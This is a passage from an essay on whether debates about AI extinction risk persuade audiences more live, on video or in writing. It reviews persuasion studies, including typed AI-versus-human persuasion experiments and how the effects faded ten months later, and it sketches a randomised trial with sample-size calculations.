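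Stiff and Mongeau report a 2008 study by Braverman in which informational messages were more persuasive in writing and personal testimony was more persuasive in audio. Advocates of AI safety use both testimony, such as Bengio's account of how ChatGPT changed his mind, and information, such as explanations of why an AI might seek power. A live event made up of personal stories could therefore persuade people well even if the underlying argument would be more persuasive in writing.

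### Political video and its transcript

The experiments described so far used dozens or hundreds of people, most of them students. Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues (2021), in *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text*, ran two much larger ones, with 7,609 Americans. One used 48 political advertisements on subjects such as climate change and the minimum wage, and the other used 24 popular YouTube clips about COVID-19. For each message, a person watched the video, read a transcript that also described the important images, or received neither.

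The researchers measured effects in standard deviations. If answers on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 30 points, an effect of 0.1 standard deviations is 3 points.

| Comparison | Political advertisements | COVID-19 clips |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that the event happened, video against text | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Agreement with the message, video against text | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Agreement with the message, text against nothing | 0.07 | 0.14 |

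Video made people more confident that an event had happened, for instance that Senator Bernie Sanders had said public colleges should be free. It did much less to make them agree with him, and it barely increased their interest in learning more. The pattern was similar regardless of people's age, party or knowledge of politics.

The effect on belief matters little for a debate between scientists, since nobody doubts that LeCun said what he said. It matters more for footage of a real incident, such as the attack on Hugging Face, which might convince people who would doubt a written report.

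In a study by Wittenberg and colleagues, reading the transcript of an advertisement moved opinion by 0.07 standard deviations, and watching the video moved it by 0.08 more. They call video's persuasive advantage minimal, which is true in absolute terms, but viewers' opinions moved about twice as far as readers'. If the same ratio held for a debate about AI that moved readers by three points, it would move viewers by about six.

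There are reasons to expect a smaller ratio. A transcript with descriptions of the pictures is dull to read, and Wittenberg and colleagues point out that an article written for readers would probably have done better. Their clips were also short and made for a mass audience, so they were more like Chaiken's easy speech than her difficult one. In both sets of results, video had an edge for simple messages. The large experiments didn't test whether that edge disappears when an argument takes an hour.

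### Typed conversations that changed opinions

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested how much typed conversations persuade people, and whether AI systems or skilled humans persuade them more. Their four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, and none involved speech.

In the first three, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged typed messages with a persuader, and rated it again. A typical conversation had six exchanges and lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The table shows how much further each persuader moved people than the control conversation did.

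| Persuader | Effect on agreement, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI systems, average of the first two experiments | 13.9 |

The human experts were 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policies themselves, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Before the second experiment, 43 of them spent another eight hours with a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They made more factual claims afterwards, but the rise from 8.3 to 9.7 could be due to chance.

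The coached debaters averaged 59 words per message and fewer than five exchanges, so they moved people by nearly ten points with under 300 words. In the AI Impacts polls, a single printed argument moved the average estimate of AI risk by about one point. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because agreeing with a policy is different from estimating the probability of extinction, and the debaters had picked policies on which they expected to persuade people. But the gap is wide enough to suggest that conversation helps, since the persuader can answer each person's doubts.

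Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI systems won because of how much they could write. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to type 54 words. When the researchers made the AI write short messages at human speed, it did as well as the coached debaters. These limits cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12, and across all the groups, this number closely tracked how persuasive the conversations were. People who relied on stories, shared values or open questions did no better than people who relied on facts.

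This result depends heavily on the medium. The debaters typed about 34 words a minute. Chaiken's law student spoke about 136, so in the same 95 seconds he could have said about 216 words, much closer to the AI's 294. Debate champions who were allowed to talk might therefore have closed much of the gap, but their listeners could not have reread anything. A typed dialogue is slower than a speech or an essay, which helps explain why Ngo and Yudkowsky needed hours to get through a few points.

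The number of inaccurate claims was about as closely linked to persuasion as the number of accurate ones, and people showed almost no ability to tell when a persuader was making things up (a correlation of 0.05). Tyler Cowen favoured written debate because it gives third parties time to check claims. These conversations had no third party, and no opponent with a reason to check claims, and the people in them evidently didn't check for themselves.

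The fourth experiment measured behaviour. People received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers, whose firm had raised money for that charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. The conversations were again in text, and canvassers presumably do most of their work aloud, so this was not a fair test of how well they do their job.

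Other experiments had already shown that typed conversations can shift firmly held beliefs. Hackenburg and colleagues cite some in which AI systems persuaded people to give up conspiracy theories and others in which they persuaded people to believe them.

### How much was left after ten months

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked the same people for their opinions again. From the three experiments on policies, 2,782 people answered, typically ten months after their conversations.

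| Persuader | Effect straight after the conversation | Effect months later |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems | 12.9 points | 1.9 points |
| Humans | 7.3 points | 0.4 points |

The AI's effect shrank to about a seventh of its original size, and the human persuaders' effect became too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave people another chance to donate and found that the effects on donations had also disappeared.

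No study of an AI-risk debate has reported anything comparable, so it is unclear whether changes in opinion about extinction fade at the same rate. They could last longer, because people who become worried about AI may read more about it. But a vote taken right after a debate measures opinion when the effect is probably largest. If the effects of debates fade as quickly as those of these conversations, a ten-point swing could shrink to less than a point by the following year.

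A small effect remained ten months later, when people who had only been telling researchers what they wanted to hear would have had little reason to continue. Some of the original change was therefore probably genuine, although most of it could still have been politeness.

### A trial that would answer the question

An experiment on the title question would use one debate about AI extinction risk and randomly assign people to attend it in person, watch the recording, read the transcript, or, as a control group, get no debate. Before and after, and again later, everyone would answer the same question about whether a specified event will happen by a specified date.

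The number of people required depends on the smallest difference worth detecting and on how much individual changes vary. Suppose the organisers want to detect a difference of 3 percentage points between two groups, and individual changes have a standard deviation of 15 points. With an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, and a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none, each group needs

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 15² / 3² ≈ 390 people

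The four groups together need nearly 1,600 participants. The standard deviation of 15 points is a plausible assumption. At the Harvard talk, most people didn't change their answer and the rest moved by roughly 20 to 25 points, which implies a standard deviation of around 13. For an organiser choosing a target, the difference matters more than the spread, because halving the difference to 1.5 points would quadruple the sample. Comparing all three media with one another also takes three tests, which increases the chance of a false positive. Correcting for this raises the requirement to about 520 per group.

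Changes in opposite directions would cancel out in an average, so the organisers should also count how many people moved by at least, say, ten points. They should compare that number with the control group's, because some people will give a different answer for no particular reason. With 390 people per group, they would probably detect the difference if 30% of one group and 40% of the other moved that far.

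The live group poses a special problem. People in one hall laugh and applaud together, so their answers are not fully independent. If m people share a room and their changes have a correlation of r, the sample has to grow by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × r

Even if the correlation between people in the same room were only 0.01, a study that put 390 people in one hall would need almost five times as many, and the organisers still couldn't separate the effect of attending from the effect of that particular evening. Rooms of 40 would be better because the factor falls to about 1.4, so roughly 14 rooms would be enough. The debaters would have to repeat the debate 14 times, and viewers should get recordings, and readers transcripts, of those same performances.

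People would also have to agree to take part in any of the four conditions before learning which one they had been assigned. Otherwise those who dislike going out would drop out of the live group and leave an unusually keen audience. Even then, some people would not turn up and some readers would give up. The organisers should still count everyone in their assigned group, because a debate that people stop reading doesn't change their minds.

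Reading a debate usually takes less time than listening to it. At the pace of Chaiken's law student, a 90-minute debate runs to about 12,000 words, which someone who reads 240 words a minute can finish in 51 minutes. The organisers could let readers stop when they liked, which is closer to ordinary life, or give them the full 90 minutes to reread, which is a fairer test of the medium. A short test of which arguments people remembered would show whether comprehension explains any difference between listeners and readers.

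A transcript is still a record of speech, so to test written debate as people practise it, the organisers would need a fifth group that reads an exchange the same debaters wrote for the experiment. The debaters would probably make different arguments in writing, as Hanson and Yudkowsky did, so a difference between this group and the live one could come from either the medium or the content. But the comparison would answer the question most organisers face, which is whether to hold a live debate or commission an exchange of essays.

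The follow-up would be the hardest part. About 69% of the people in Hackenburg and colleagues' policy experiments answered the later survey. At that rate, each group would have to start with about 570 people for 390 to remain. If a 3-point difference between media also shrank to a seventh of its size, the organisers would need roughly 20,000 people per group to detect it. A follow-up after a month would be more likely to detect a difference, and could at least rule out the possibility that a live debate still shifts people's views several points more than a transcript does.
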